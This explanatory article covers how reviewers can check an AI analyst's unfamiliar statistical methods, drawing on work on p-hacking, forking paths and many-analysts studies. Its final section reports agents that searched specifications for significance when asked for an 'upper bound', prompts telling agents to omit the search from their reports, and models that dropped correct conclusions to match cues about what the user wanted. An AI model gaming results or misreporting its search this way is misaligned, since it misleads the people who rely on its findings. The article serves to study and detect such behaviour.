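# Verifying an AI's Analysis Plan When Its Methods Are Unfamiliar to Reviewers

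## Analysis plans and the choices inside them

An analysis plan is the set of choices that leads from a question and a dataset to a reported result. It covers which records to keep, how to measure the outcome, which other variables to adjust for, which statistical model to fit, and how to express the uncertainty. Researchers have usually made these choices themselves and had colleagues check them, but now an AI analyst often makes them. An AI analyst is a language-model agent that inspects data, writes and runs analysis code, and reports a result. It may choose a method that its reviewers have never used and would not have chosen, and report that the method works better, which the reviewers then have to verify.

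The research organisation METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to complete a task, and Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave its data to AI analysts. Suppose a review team does the same, with p-values invented for this example. The reviewers would compare the logarithm of completion time with and without AI, developer by developer, and get a p-value of 0.11. The agent instead uses an estimator that nobody on the team would have picked, which weights each task by how variable its completion times appear, and gets a p-value of 0.02. The agent's report calls this estimator more efficient. It may well be, and a more precise estimator tends to give a smaller p-value when there is an effect to find. But the reviewers would see the same 0.02 if the agent had tried thirty estimators and kept the one with the smallest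 p-value.

The estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. For the METR data, Bertran and colleagues fixed it as the within-developer ratio of geometric mean completion time with AI to that without AI. A specification is one combination of variables, sample, model and method of inference, and many specifications can aim at the same estimand. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary across repeated draws of the data. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect and the model's assumptions held. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 counts as "statistically significant". The false-positive rate of a procedure is how often it yields a significant result when no effect exists. That rate is 5% for a single valid test, fixed in advance, at the 5% level.

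A new estimator can lower the p-value by giving a larger estimate or a smaller standard error. A smaller standard error may mean that the method uses the data better, or it may be wrong, as when a model treats fifty measurements on one person as if they came from fifty people.

Even routine steps in an analysis leave a lot of room for choice. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, looked through roughly 30 articles in one psychology journal to see how researchers treat implausibly fast answers in reaction-time experiments. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, some dropped anything more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others used a cut-off of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily incorrect, so an analyst can defend whichever one gives the most favorable result.

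### P-hacking, forking paths and HARKing

Specification search means trying several specifications and letting their results influence which one to report. P-hacking is specification search aimed at a statistically significant result. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is a different fault, which the psychologist Norbert Kerr named in 1998. The analyst finds a pattern in the data and then presents it as the hypothesis held all along. A report can contain HARKing even if every number in it is right, because the falsehood is about when the analyst formed the hypothesis.

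The fourth idea is subtler. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that an analyst can run exactly one test, with no fishing at all, and still have a multiple-testing problem. They wrote y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for all the choices about exclusions, coding, controls and comparisons, and set out four procedures:

1. T(y): a single test with nothing to choose.
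2. T(y; φ): one test out of many possible ones, with φ fixed before the data arrive.
3. T(y; φ(y)): one test, but with choices that depend on the data, so that different data would have led to a different test.
4. T(y; φ_best(y)): many tests, of which the analyst reports the best.

Gelman and Loken observed that researchers who hear the criticism take it as an accusation of procedure 4 and reply that they ran only one analysis, as though that showed they had followed procedure 2. Gelman and Loken thought most of them were following procedure 3. They pointed to two papers from the same journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. They defined peak fertility as days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied fertility and voting, compared days 7–14 with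 days 17–25 and discarded the rest. The clothing paper reported an effect across all women, and the voting paper reported a contrast between single and committed women. Each set of choices follows sensibly from theory. But if the clothing data had shown a lot of red on the earliest days of the cycle, dropping those days would have seemed just as sensible, and there was a published precedent for it.

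A p-value is a statement about data that never occurred, so Gelman and Loken argued that its calculation must include what the analyst would have done with those other data. They accepted that it sounds paradoxical to fault people for analyses they never ran. They had more sympathy for the researcher who says "we found what we found". That researcher may report the pattern, but can no longer say that chance alone would produce something so extreme less than 5% of the time.

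FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* separates forking paths from p-hacking by intent. Intent is an awkward test to apply to a program, and Gelman and Loken's four procedures don't depend on it. They also show why telling an agent not to p-hack is at best a partial remedy. The instruction addresses procedure 4, running many tests and reporting the best result, but not procedure 3, running a single test that would have been different if the data had been different. A log that shows only one test therefore doesn't rule out procedure 3. A reviewer can, however, give an agent altered data and see which test it picks, which is hard to do with a psychologist who has already seen the real data.

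### The arithmetic of many tries

Suppose there is no real effect and an analyst runs k independent tests at the 5% level. Each test has a 0.95 chance of coming out non-significant, so all k do with probability 0.95^k, and the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^k.

If every null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. It first exceeds 50% at 14 tests.

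Specifications fitted to one dataset are correlated because they share most of their rows and often most of their variables, so when one gives a false positive, similar ones tend to as well. If two specifications always agree, they amount to one test, and the chance of at least one false positive stays at 5%. For ordinary two-sided tests with roughly normal statistics, correlation can only lower this rate from the formula's value, and never below the 5% of a single test. Each added specification still raises the rate unless it duplicates an earlier one. In one simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher started with 10 observations per group, tested again after adding each new observation per group, and stopped at significance or at 50 per group. Successive tests used almost the same data. About forty independent tests would give at least one false positive 87% of the time, while the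 simulated researcher got one 22% of the time, more than four times the nominal rate.

Their main simulations covered four ordinary kinds of flexibility, each over 15,000 samples of pure noise. The last column below is calculated from their rates and gives the number of independent tests that would produce the same rate under the formula.

| Flexibility | False positives at p < 0.05 | Equivalent independent tests |
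|---|---|---|
| A: two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| B: adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| C: adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with treatment | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| D: dropping, or keeping, one of three conditions | 12.6% | 2.6 |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.0 |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 7.2 |
| All four | 60.7% | 18.2 |

Each choice looks harmless on its own, but together they multiply the number of possible analyses, because every option for the outcome can go with every option for the covariate and the sample.

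Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with real participants. They reported that 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and that, after adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040), an effect no song could have. Every sentence of this report was true, but it omitted details that they disclosed in a full version printed alongside it. The study had 34 participants, some of whom heard a third song and were left out of the short report. The experimenters had checked for significance after about every ten people and had no stopping rule. Father's age was one of a dozen or so measures, which also included political orientation and the square root of 100. Without father's age in the model, p was 0.33.

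They rejected the obvious repair, a stricter threshold when there have been more tries, because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding or how strongly those choices overlap, and because the analyst would also have to choose the rule for the correction. They had a similar worry about Bayesian statistics, which gives the analyst a new set of analyses in addition to the old ones. An agent's unfamiliar estimator, whatever its merits, also adds to the analyses the agent can choose from.

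### Same data, different analysts

None of this requires bad faith or incompetence. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked them to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, in 146,028 player–referee pairs. The teams reported odds ratios (the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned) from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of covariates. Their results varied this much even though they had commented on one another's methods before finalising their own. Neither the teams' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor the peer ratings of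 their analyses explained much of the variation in results.

Some of that spread arises because analysts interpreted the question differently. "More likely" might mean the raw difference between players or the difference that remains after accounting for position and playing style, and these are separate estimands. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in their own experiments so that all analysts would be estimating the same quantity.

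One of the 29 teams used Dirichlet-process Bayesian clustering, which sorts cases into groups without fixing the number of groups beforehand. Only 3 of the project's analysts described themselves as familiar with it, compared with 34 for multiple regression. The team's odds ratio was 1.71 with a 95% interval from 1.70 to 1.72, while a typical mixed-effects logistic regression on the same records gave 1.38 with an interval from 1.12 to 1.71. The clustering interval was dozens of times narrower, but Silberzahn and colleagues list the analysis as having no covariates and no allowance for the same players and referees appearing in many rows. Leaving out that allowance can make an interval far too narrow. The coordinators sent each approach to reviewers who knew the technique, so at most three people could review this one.

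Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis...*, repeated the exercise with 73 teams testing the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. They tried to remove the motive for p-hacking by making every team that finished a co-author, whatever it found, and by having teams submit their plans before running their models. Of the 1,253 models with numerical results, about a quarter gave significantly negative estimates, 16.9% gave significantly positive ones, and the rest gave estimates not distinguishable from zero. Of 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that these data could not test it. No two models were identical. Breznau and colleagues coded 107 analytic decisions and researcher characteristics, but these left 95.2% of the variance in the estimates unexplained.

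The teams' disagreement looks more alarming when measured by statistical significance than by effect size. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90% of the standardised estimates lay within 0.037 of zero. With tens of thousands of survey respondents, even a minute effect in either direction can reach significance, so the teams disagreed far more about significance than about size. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, added that the teams were testing several hypotheses, with six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration, and that much of the variation lay between models from the same team. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al.*, agreed that effect sizes deserve more attention, but noted that a sizeable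 minority of conclusions had still supported the hypothesis.

The critics seem right about the effect sizes. That does little to reassure the reviewers of the coding trial, because their agent has offered them a better p-value, and these teams disagreed most about significance.

Both projects used a single question, which may have been unusually ambiguous. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, sampled 100 published studies and had at least five people independently reanalyse one claim from each. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect within a narrow tolerance of ±0.05 standard deviations, but 74% reached the same conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. So a competent second analyst will usually agree with the first about the conclusion but usually get a different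 effect size.

### What an AI analyst changes

The football project ran for about twenty months. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each of their AI agents fit 100 specifications to a dataset and choose one to report, which took roughly fifteen minutes and cost less than two dollars. A human analyst looking for a better answer eventually runs out of time or energy, but an agent can keep going and use each round of results to guide the next. If the 100 specifications were independent, a false positive would be almost certain. They aren't, so the true rate is lower, but nobody can tell from the final report by how much. The reported p-value would be the same whether the agent tried its estimator first or hundredth because, as Miao and colleagues explain, it concerns a fixed analysis that has already been selected.

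The search is also easier to see when an agent runs the analyses, because the software that runs the agent can save each specification with its code, its output and the agent's stated reason for trying it. A researcher's abandoned regressions mostly leave no trace, and even Breznau and colleagues, who set out to catalogue every step, concluded that many decisions were too small for the people making them to notice. In the coding trial, the reviewers could count the estimators tried before the one with p = 0.02, provided that the logging was complete and that whoever ran the agent handed over every run.

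## What counts as a real improvement in method

By counting the estimators that the agent tried, the reviewers would learn how far to discount its p-value of 0.02. They wouldn't learn whether the estimator is better than their own, because an analyst can find a good method by luck on the thirtieth attempt or pick a bad one on the first.

A method is a real improvement on another if it estimates the same estimand with lower error or with better-calibrated uncertainty, and if the advantage also appears in data that played no part in choosing the method. Error is the distance between the estimate and the true value. Statisticians usually average its square over many imagined repetitions of the study, which gives

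mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average estimate is from the true value, and variance is how much the estimates scatter around their average. Uncertainty is well calibrated if, for example, 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of the repetitions.

A method can have lower error but worse calibration. Suppose the reviewers' method has no bias and a standard error of 2, so its mean squared error is 4. The agent's method has a bias of 1 and a standard error of 1.5, so its mean squared error is lower, at 3.25. But if its 95% intervals ignore the bias, they contain the true value only about 90% of the time. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the reviewers wanted a good single estimate or a trustworthy interval, and they should decide that before they see the results.

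In a real dataset nobody knows the true value, so nobody can read a method's error off a report. What reviewers can read off is a p-value, an effect size or a benchmark score, and none of these is the same thing:

- A better method can raise the p-value. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed 50 trials and found that a few results lost significance under a more precise method. They suggested that some of those results had only been significant because of chance differences between the groups.
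- A larger effect is worse if it is further from the truth. If AI really saves programmers 5% of their time, an estimate of 13% is worse than an estimate of 6%.
- A benchmark score depends on who chose the benchmark and when. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, made a method that they had invented, and expected to have no advantage, look superior to established ones.

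Novelty doesn't count for or against a method. It does mean that the reviewers have less experience of how the method goes wrong.

### Four ways of only looking better

The reported result may be the best of many. Suppose 30 forecasting methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an agent scores each on 400 cases. Chance moves each score by about 2.3 percentage points, so if the scores were independent, the best of the 30 would score around 75%. On new cases it would fall back to about 70%. An analyst can also clean the data in several ways and report the best result. In the simulations in *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking strategies, an analyst who worked through 12 ways of removing outliers from pure noise got a significant result almost 30% of the time.

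The agent may also have changed the question. In the coding trial, suppose half the tasks are routine, and AI cuts completion time by 18% on those but adds 10% on the hard ones. Over all tasks, the ratio of geometric means is 0.95. Routine tasks probably have steadier completion times, so an estimator that favours steady tasks might give them 80% of the weight, and the ratio becomes 0.87. The apparent time saving rises from 5% to 13% because the second figure describes a different mix of tasks.

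More familiar methods can also change which quantity is estimated. The FDA guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) describes a hypothetical trial in which half the patients carry a biomarker. The drug raises their success rate from 33.3% to 80%, and the other patients' rate from 4% to 25%. The odds ratio is 8.0 within each half but 4.8 for all patients together, even though there is no bias. An agent that replaced a plain comparison with a logistic regression adjusting for the biomarker would report 8.0 instead of 4.8. Both are correct, but 8.0 measures the drug's effect among patients with the same biomarker status, while 4.8 measures its effect across the whole population.

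Sometimes a method scores well because information has leaked to it from the test data. Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 70%, and 200 of the 1,000 cases in its test set also appear in its training data. If it has memorised those 200, it gets all of them right, plus 560 of the other 800, and scores 76%. This can happen by accident, such as when someone carelessly merges two files.

Finally, the stated uncertainty may be too small. Suppose researchers assign each of 20 school classes of 25 pupils to one of two teaching programmes, and an agent analyses the results as if there were 500 unrelated pupils. If the correlation between classmates' scores is 0.2, the true variance is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times the stated variance, so the true standard error is 2.4 times the stated one. A result three stated standard errors from zero has a stated p-value of 0.003 but a true p-value of about 0.2.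 The agent's "95%" intervals contain the true value about 58% of the time.

### Two covariate adjustments that look alike

A baseline covariate is a variable that researchers record before they assign treatments, such as a patient's age or initial symptom score. Adjusting for baseline covariates can be a real improvement or a form of p-hacking, and the published table may look much the same either way.

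Take a trial with 200 patients in each of two groups and an outcome whose standard deviation is 20. The difference between the groups is 3.5. Its standard error is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2.0, so p = 0.08. But the analysis plan, written before the trial began, named the patients' initial symptom score as a covariate. This score has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, so it accounts for a share R² = 0.36 of the outcome's variance. Adjustment removes that share from the noise:

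adjusted variance ≈ (1 − R²) × unadjusted variance.

The factor here is 0.64, so the standard error falls from 2.0 to √0.64 × 2.0 = 1.6. If the estimate stays at 3.5, the p-value becomes 0.03. An unadjusted trial would need 400/0.64 = 625 patients to be as precise.

Adjusting for the initial score is legitimate because random assignment means that the score can differ between the groups only by chance, and a linear adjustment still estimates the same average effect. The estimate usually moves a little because the adjustment subtracts the part of the difference that comes from one group having started out sicker. Shao and colleagues found that these shifts were roughly symmetric around zero across their 50 trials. The FDA accepts the practice but asks companies to specify the procedure in detail before anyone compares outcomes between the groups, and its reviewers give most weight to that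 prespecified analysis.

Now suppose that a second analyst has a trial of the same size, and the treatment does nothing. The analyst tries thirty sets of covariates and reports the set with the smallest p-value. With invented numbers, the two reports might contain the following:

| | Covariate named in advance | Best of thirty sets |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates | initial score | initial score, age, weight |
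| Estimate | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Standard error | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| False-positive rate of the procedure | 5% | well above 5% |

Only the last row differs in any way that matters, and no ordinary report would include it.

If R² is 0.36, reporting the smaller of the adjusted and unadjusted p-values raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%. Lu and Ding (2025), in *Rerandomization for covariate balance mitigates p-hacking caused by strategically selecting covariates*, analysed a search through every subset of the available covariates. Five covariates give 2⁵ = 32 subsets, close to the thirty here. They proved that in large trials of a treatment that affects nobody, the smallest p-value falls below 0.05 more than 5% of the time unless the covariates have no power to predict the outcome. In their simulations, the false-positive rate rose as the covariates became more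 numerous or more predictive. Predictive covariates are the ones worth adjusting for, but a chance imbalance in one has a bigger effect on the estimate, so including or omitting it gives the analyst a wider range of results to choose from.

Lu and Ding propose redrawing the random assignment until the groups are closely balanced on the covariates, so that all the adjusted analyses give nearly the same result. With five covariates and only the best-balanced 1% of assignments allowed, searching through all of these analyses has a false-positive rate of at most about 6.3%. But researchers have to do this before the trial starts, and it doesn't protect against other searches, such as those over subgroups or outlier rules. Lu and Ding still recommend naming the main analysis in advance.

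Adjusting for a covariate can be legitimate even if reviewers don't understand the covariate. In *Adjusting for covariates in randomized clinical trials for drugs and biological products* (2023), Rubin, an FDA statistician, considered a machine-learning model trained on earlier studies and used to predict each new patient's outcome. That prediction can serve as a covariate, and the inference remains valid even if the model is a "black box". If the model is poor, the adjustment gains little precision. *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) contains formulas for how much smaller a trial can be when it uses such a score. So if an AI analyst proposes an unfamiliar score, reviewers can skip its inner workings and check that the AI fixed it without using the new trial's outcomes and that it uses only baseline information.

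Reviewers can also ask whether the size of the gain is plausible. Shao and colleagues compared adjusted with unadjusted analyses for 574 treatment–outcome pairs. The median reduction in variance was 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes, which shrinks the standard error by about 7% and 2%. The machine-learning estimators were no more precise than simple regression, and one of them returned no result for up to 12% of the yes-or-no comparisons. If an agent reports that adjustment halved the standard error, that implies an R² of 0.75. This can happen, for instance when the covariate is an earlier measurement of the same stable trait, but reviewers should ask about it.

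All of this depends on random assignment. Without it, a covariate can be related to both the treatment and the outcome, and replacing it with a weaker one then biases the estimate. *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* simulates researchers who replace the correct control variable with others until the result is significant. The replacement helps them reach significance by inflating the estimate and by changing its standard error.

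### How often a good-looking proposal is truly better

The false-pass rate of a check is the share of proposals with no real advantage that pass it. Suppose agents propose 1,000 unfamiliar methods, of which 100 are truly better. If 90% of those 100 look good in the report, and so do 50% of the other 900, then 540 proposals look good and only 90 of them, or 17%, are truly better. A false-pass rate of 50% is plausible, since Simmons and colleagues got significant results from 60.7% of their pure-noise samples by combining four ordinary kinds of flexibility.

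In general, if a share π of proposals are truly better, s is the share of those that pass, and f is the false-pass rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(truly better | passed) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If only 5% of the worthless proposals pass the check, 45 get through instead of 450, and the share of passing proposals that are truly better rises to 90 out of 135, or 67%. Catching every truly better method (s = 100%) while f stayed at 50% would raise that share to only 18%.

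The starting 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share truly better before any check | After a check with a 50% false-pass rate | After a check with a 5% false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 9% | 49% |
| 10% | 17% | 67% |
| 25% | 38% | 86% |
| 50% | 64% | 95% |

Reviewers who disagree about an agent's proposal may therefore agree about the check and disagree about how often such proposals turn out well. They could settle some of that disagreement by recording how past proposals turned out. A check's false-pass rate also varies with the circumstances. Requiring p to be below 0.05 gives a false-pass rate of 5% when the agent runs one valid test, and a much higher rate when it runs hundreds. Two checks with rates of 50% and 10% would together let through 5% of worthless proposals if their mistakes were independent, but a data leak could easily get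 a worthless proposal past both.

### Rejecting sound methods

A team could cut its false-pass rate to zero by refusing every unfamiliar method, but in the example above it would also lose all 100 of the truly better ones. A team that refused the covariate adjustment in the 400-patient trial would need another 225 patients to get the same precision.

One widely used method had a slow start of this kind. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed that researchers testing many hypotheses control the expected proportion of false discoveries among the hypotheses they reject, instead of the chance of making even one false rejection. This changes the question, but openly and with reasons. Benjamini recalled in an interview, Stats + Stories' *The False Discovery Rate*, that publication took "three journals and almost five years". This is only one case, and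 people remember it because the method succeeded.

Grant review provides more systematic evidence. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, although a bit more novelty helped proposals that had little of it. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that riskier projects were markedly less likely to be renewed, and that the penalty tended to be larger for more novel research. Neither result proves that the reviewers were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues could not randomise how novel a proposal was, and they couldn't rule out that novel ideas do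 work out worse on average.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and the variation in distance accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. They thought this was because experts notice more faults. If the same holds for analysis plans, reviewers would be too harsh on a method that is new to everyone and too lenient on one that is routine in another field but new to them. An AI analyst can propose either kind, and the reviewers may not know which one they are judging.

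Journals seem to treat novelty better than grant reviewers do. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied some 27,000 submissions to 49 journals. It measured novelty by the rarest combinations of journals in a paper's reference list, and conventionality by the typical combination. The average acceptance rate was 32%. The rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth, and the rate for the most conventional fifth was 19.9 points higher than for the least conventional. A paper can score high on both measures if it adds a few unusual combinations to an otherwise familiar list. Unusual citations are a crude proxy for an unusual estimator, so these findings apply only loosely to new methods. Journals may be more receptive than grant reviewers because a finished paper has results that can persuade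 sceptics, while a grant proposal has only a plan. An agent's results will persuade reviewers in the same way, which is good only if the results are sound.

AI reviewers may also fail to recognise or reward novelty. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list this among the concerns that earlier researchers had raised about AI reviewers.

### When the answer can be checked directly

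In mathematics, reviewers can sometimes accept a strange result from an AI within hours. The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n new ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points, however far apart, to the same place, and that another polynomial map reverses it.

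In July 2026, work by the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, which Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Its third component is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, which at the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, matching the third coordinate of the shared output. The remaining checks use the same kind of arithmetic but take a little longer. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the map with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. The formal entry is dated the day of the announcement.

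Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map, since he counted about 1,300 coefficients that all had to vanish, against 120 free coefficients in a general polynomial of the same degree. Even after working out a geometric account, he had no fully satisfactory explanation for one step. None of this affects whether the counterexample is right. If Fable had tried a million maps and discarded all but one, that map would still send the three points to the same place, whereas reviewers can learn almost nothing from a p-value that is the smallest of a million.

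Parts of a statistical proposal are mathematics, and reviewers can check those parts in the same way. The agent in the coding trial might prove that its weights give the smallest possible variance when the variability of each task's completion time is known. A correct proof would not by itself justify the p-value of 0.02, because the agent has to estimate that variability from the trial's own data.

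## How AI analysts choose among possible analyses

How much the reviewers should distrust the p-value of 0.02 depends partly on how agents usually arrive at such numbers. In 2026 several research groups gave agents a dataset and a question, ran them many times and recorded which analyses they chose. An agent and its reviewers might choose different methods because many are defensible, because the agent's prompt pushed it towards a wanted answer, or because the agent made a statistical mistake. Some of the experiments separated these causes.

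### Variety under a neutral prompt

AI agents can be more uniform than people when nothing hints at a preferred result. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeat a finance project in which 164 human teams had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. Each hypothesis was that some quantity, such as market efficiency or clients' share of trading volume, had not changed over time. To test a hypothesis, an analyst must choose how to measure the quantity, whether to compute it daily or over another period, how to model a trend and what to do about outliers.

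The agents mostly made the same choices as one another. To estimate a trend, they usually added a straight line to a model of the raw values, while the human teams were more evenly split between that and averaging the relative or logarithmic changes. The agents almost never worked with daily figures, as many teams did, and they rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing periods of the trading day. On the hypotheses that required more choices, their estimates were less scattered than the teams' and centred on different values. Huang and colleagues traced this shift mainly to the choice of statistical model. The shift remained when they compared the agents with only the best human work.

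Huang and colleagues use "errors" to mean departures from human practice, and they take no position on whether the agents or the people were right. A reviewer who reran GPT-5.2 and kept getting the same answer would learn what the model tends to do, but little about whether the method suits the data.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found much more variety. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI), 20 times each on the question Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams, whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They then compared these runs with the work of 20 of those teams, drawn at random.

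| | 20 human teams | 20 Claude Code runs | 20 Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications in total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Range per team or run | 1–54 | 14–107 | 2–58 |
| Median overlap between two specifications | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Share including Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Overlap here is the number of analytic choices that two specifications share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical specifications score 1.

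Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that neither agent settles on one standard analysis and that Codex matches the diversity of human teams. This holds for the number of specifications, but Codex's specifications were much more alike than the human ones, and 95% of its runs used ordinary linear regression. By that measure, Codex looks rather like GPT-5.2 in the finance study, and only Claude Code looks like the human teams.

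Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Claude Code ran about 53 specifications each time, but it sometimes repeated the same robustness check around one preferred specification. An agent can run fifty checks and still choose the same main analysis every time. Huang and colleagues instead recorded the path each run took to its answer.

Their agent also worked under an unusual restriction because the trading data were confidential. It saw only a description of the data and wrote code that the researchers ran for it. It revised the code when it failed or left results missing, but it couldn't explore the data and follow up on what it found. This is close to the case in Gelman and Loken's scheme where the analyst fixes every choice before the data arrive. The narrow range of its analyses is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can look at its results and try again.

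The choice of AI model also affects the analysis. City Journal, a policy magazine, described an experiment in which 150 Claude Code agents answered questions about New York Stock Exchange data. The agents largely agreed on some questions and differed hugely on others. For example, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found the opposite trend from those that counted shares. Different versions of Claude favoured different statistical models and time periods. Peer review from another AI led the agents to revise their work but did not bring them to agreement. Seeing leading papers on similar questions often did, because the agents imitated those papers. Agents that agree may therefore have copied the same source.

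Bertran and colleagues' results also varied widely, even though they had fixed the estimand. For example, when they tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. But they deliberately created variety by using four models, five versions of the prompt and a sampling setting that makes a model's output more random. One agent with one prompt would probably produce less varied results.

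Asking agents from two companies gives a review team only partly independent opinions. The median overlap between a Claude Code specification and a Codex one was 0.55, higher than the overlap of either agent's specifications with human ones (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

### Asking for a particular answer

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers with null results. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for measuring specification search, both agents refused an open request for significant results and called it misconduct. Both complied when the researchers asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, found by trying alternative approaches and reporting the most significant result. The agents wrote nested loops over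 the available options and ranked the output by significance.

Users can have legitimate reasons to want an upper bound. The package's documentation recommends that an agent supply the bound, disclose that it is the most extreme result of a search, describe the search, and warn readers not to treat its p-value as an ordinary one. The bound is harmful when someone presents it as an ordinary estimate, and the agent can't know whether its user will do that.

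How much such a request can achieve depends on the research design. *p-hacking-skills* includes artificial datasets with no true effect. One imitates a regression discontinuity study, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as candidates who barely won and candidates who barely lost. In that dataset, some specifications corrected the estimate for bias. Of these, 18% were statistically significant when the standard error ignored the correction, compared with 1% when it accounted for the correction. A reviewer of such a study could therefore start by checking whether the standard error accounts for any bias correction.

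In another dataset, which follows the same units over time, 1,268 of 25,920 specifications were significant. This is about the 5% that chance would produce, but it gives a searching agent plenty to choose from. The significant specification closest to the planned analysis differed from it in only three choices, each of which looks like a matter of taste: how to define the outcome, which stable differences between units to remove, and how to group related observations when computing the standard error.

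Bertran and colleagues measured how much a prompt can change an agent's conclusion, using five prompts over 4,946 runs on three datasets. One prompt was neutral. In another, they told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, and in a third, that it was true and a manuscript depended on the result. In the last two, they told the agent to search for the most supportive specification and called the exercise a "red-team stress test", which makes the search sound respectable. In the stronger of these two, they also told the agent to leave the stress test out of its report and to treat maximising the evidence as its primary goal.

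Runs under the stronger search prompt judged the hypothesis supported more often than runs under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television-news data and 66 points for METR's coding trial. Telling the agent what to believe had much less effect, and the sceptical and enthusiastic prompts gave fairly similar results. The search prompts also advised the agent in detail to use one-sided tests, favourable standard errors and convenient exclusions. The 66 points therefore show how much a determined user could influence an agent's conclusions, and a user who merely sounds hopeful would influence them much less. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the stronger search prompt and 23% of the neutral ones. Dropping the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

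*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) found that the models most likely to reach the correct conclusion under a neutral prompt were often the most likely to abandon it when the prompt hinted at the conclusion the user wanted. Allen and Peterson tested fourteen models on artificial data about the effect of hospital mergers on prices, with 18 merged hospitals and 32 others. They built a known effect into the data and made it differ between subgroups and appear only after a delay, so that an analyst would have realistic choices to make. They then varied the cues about which conclusion the user wanted while keeping the data and the question the same.

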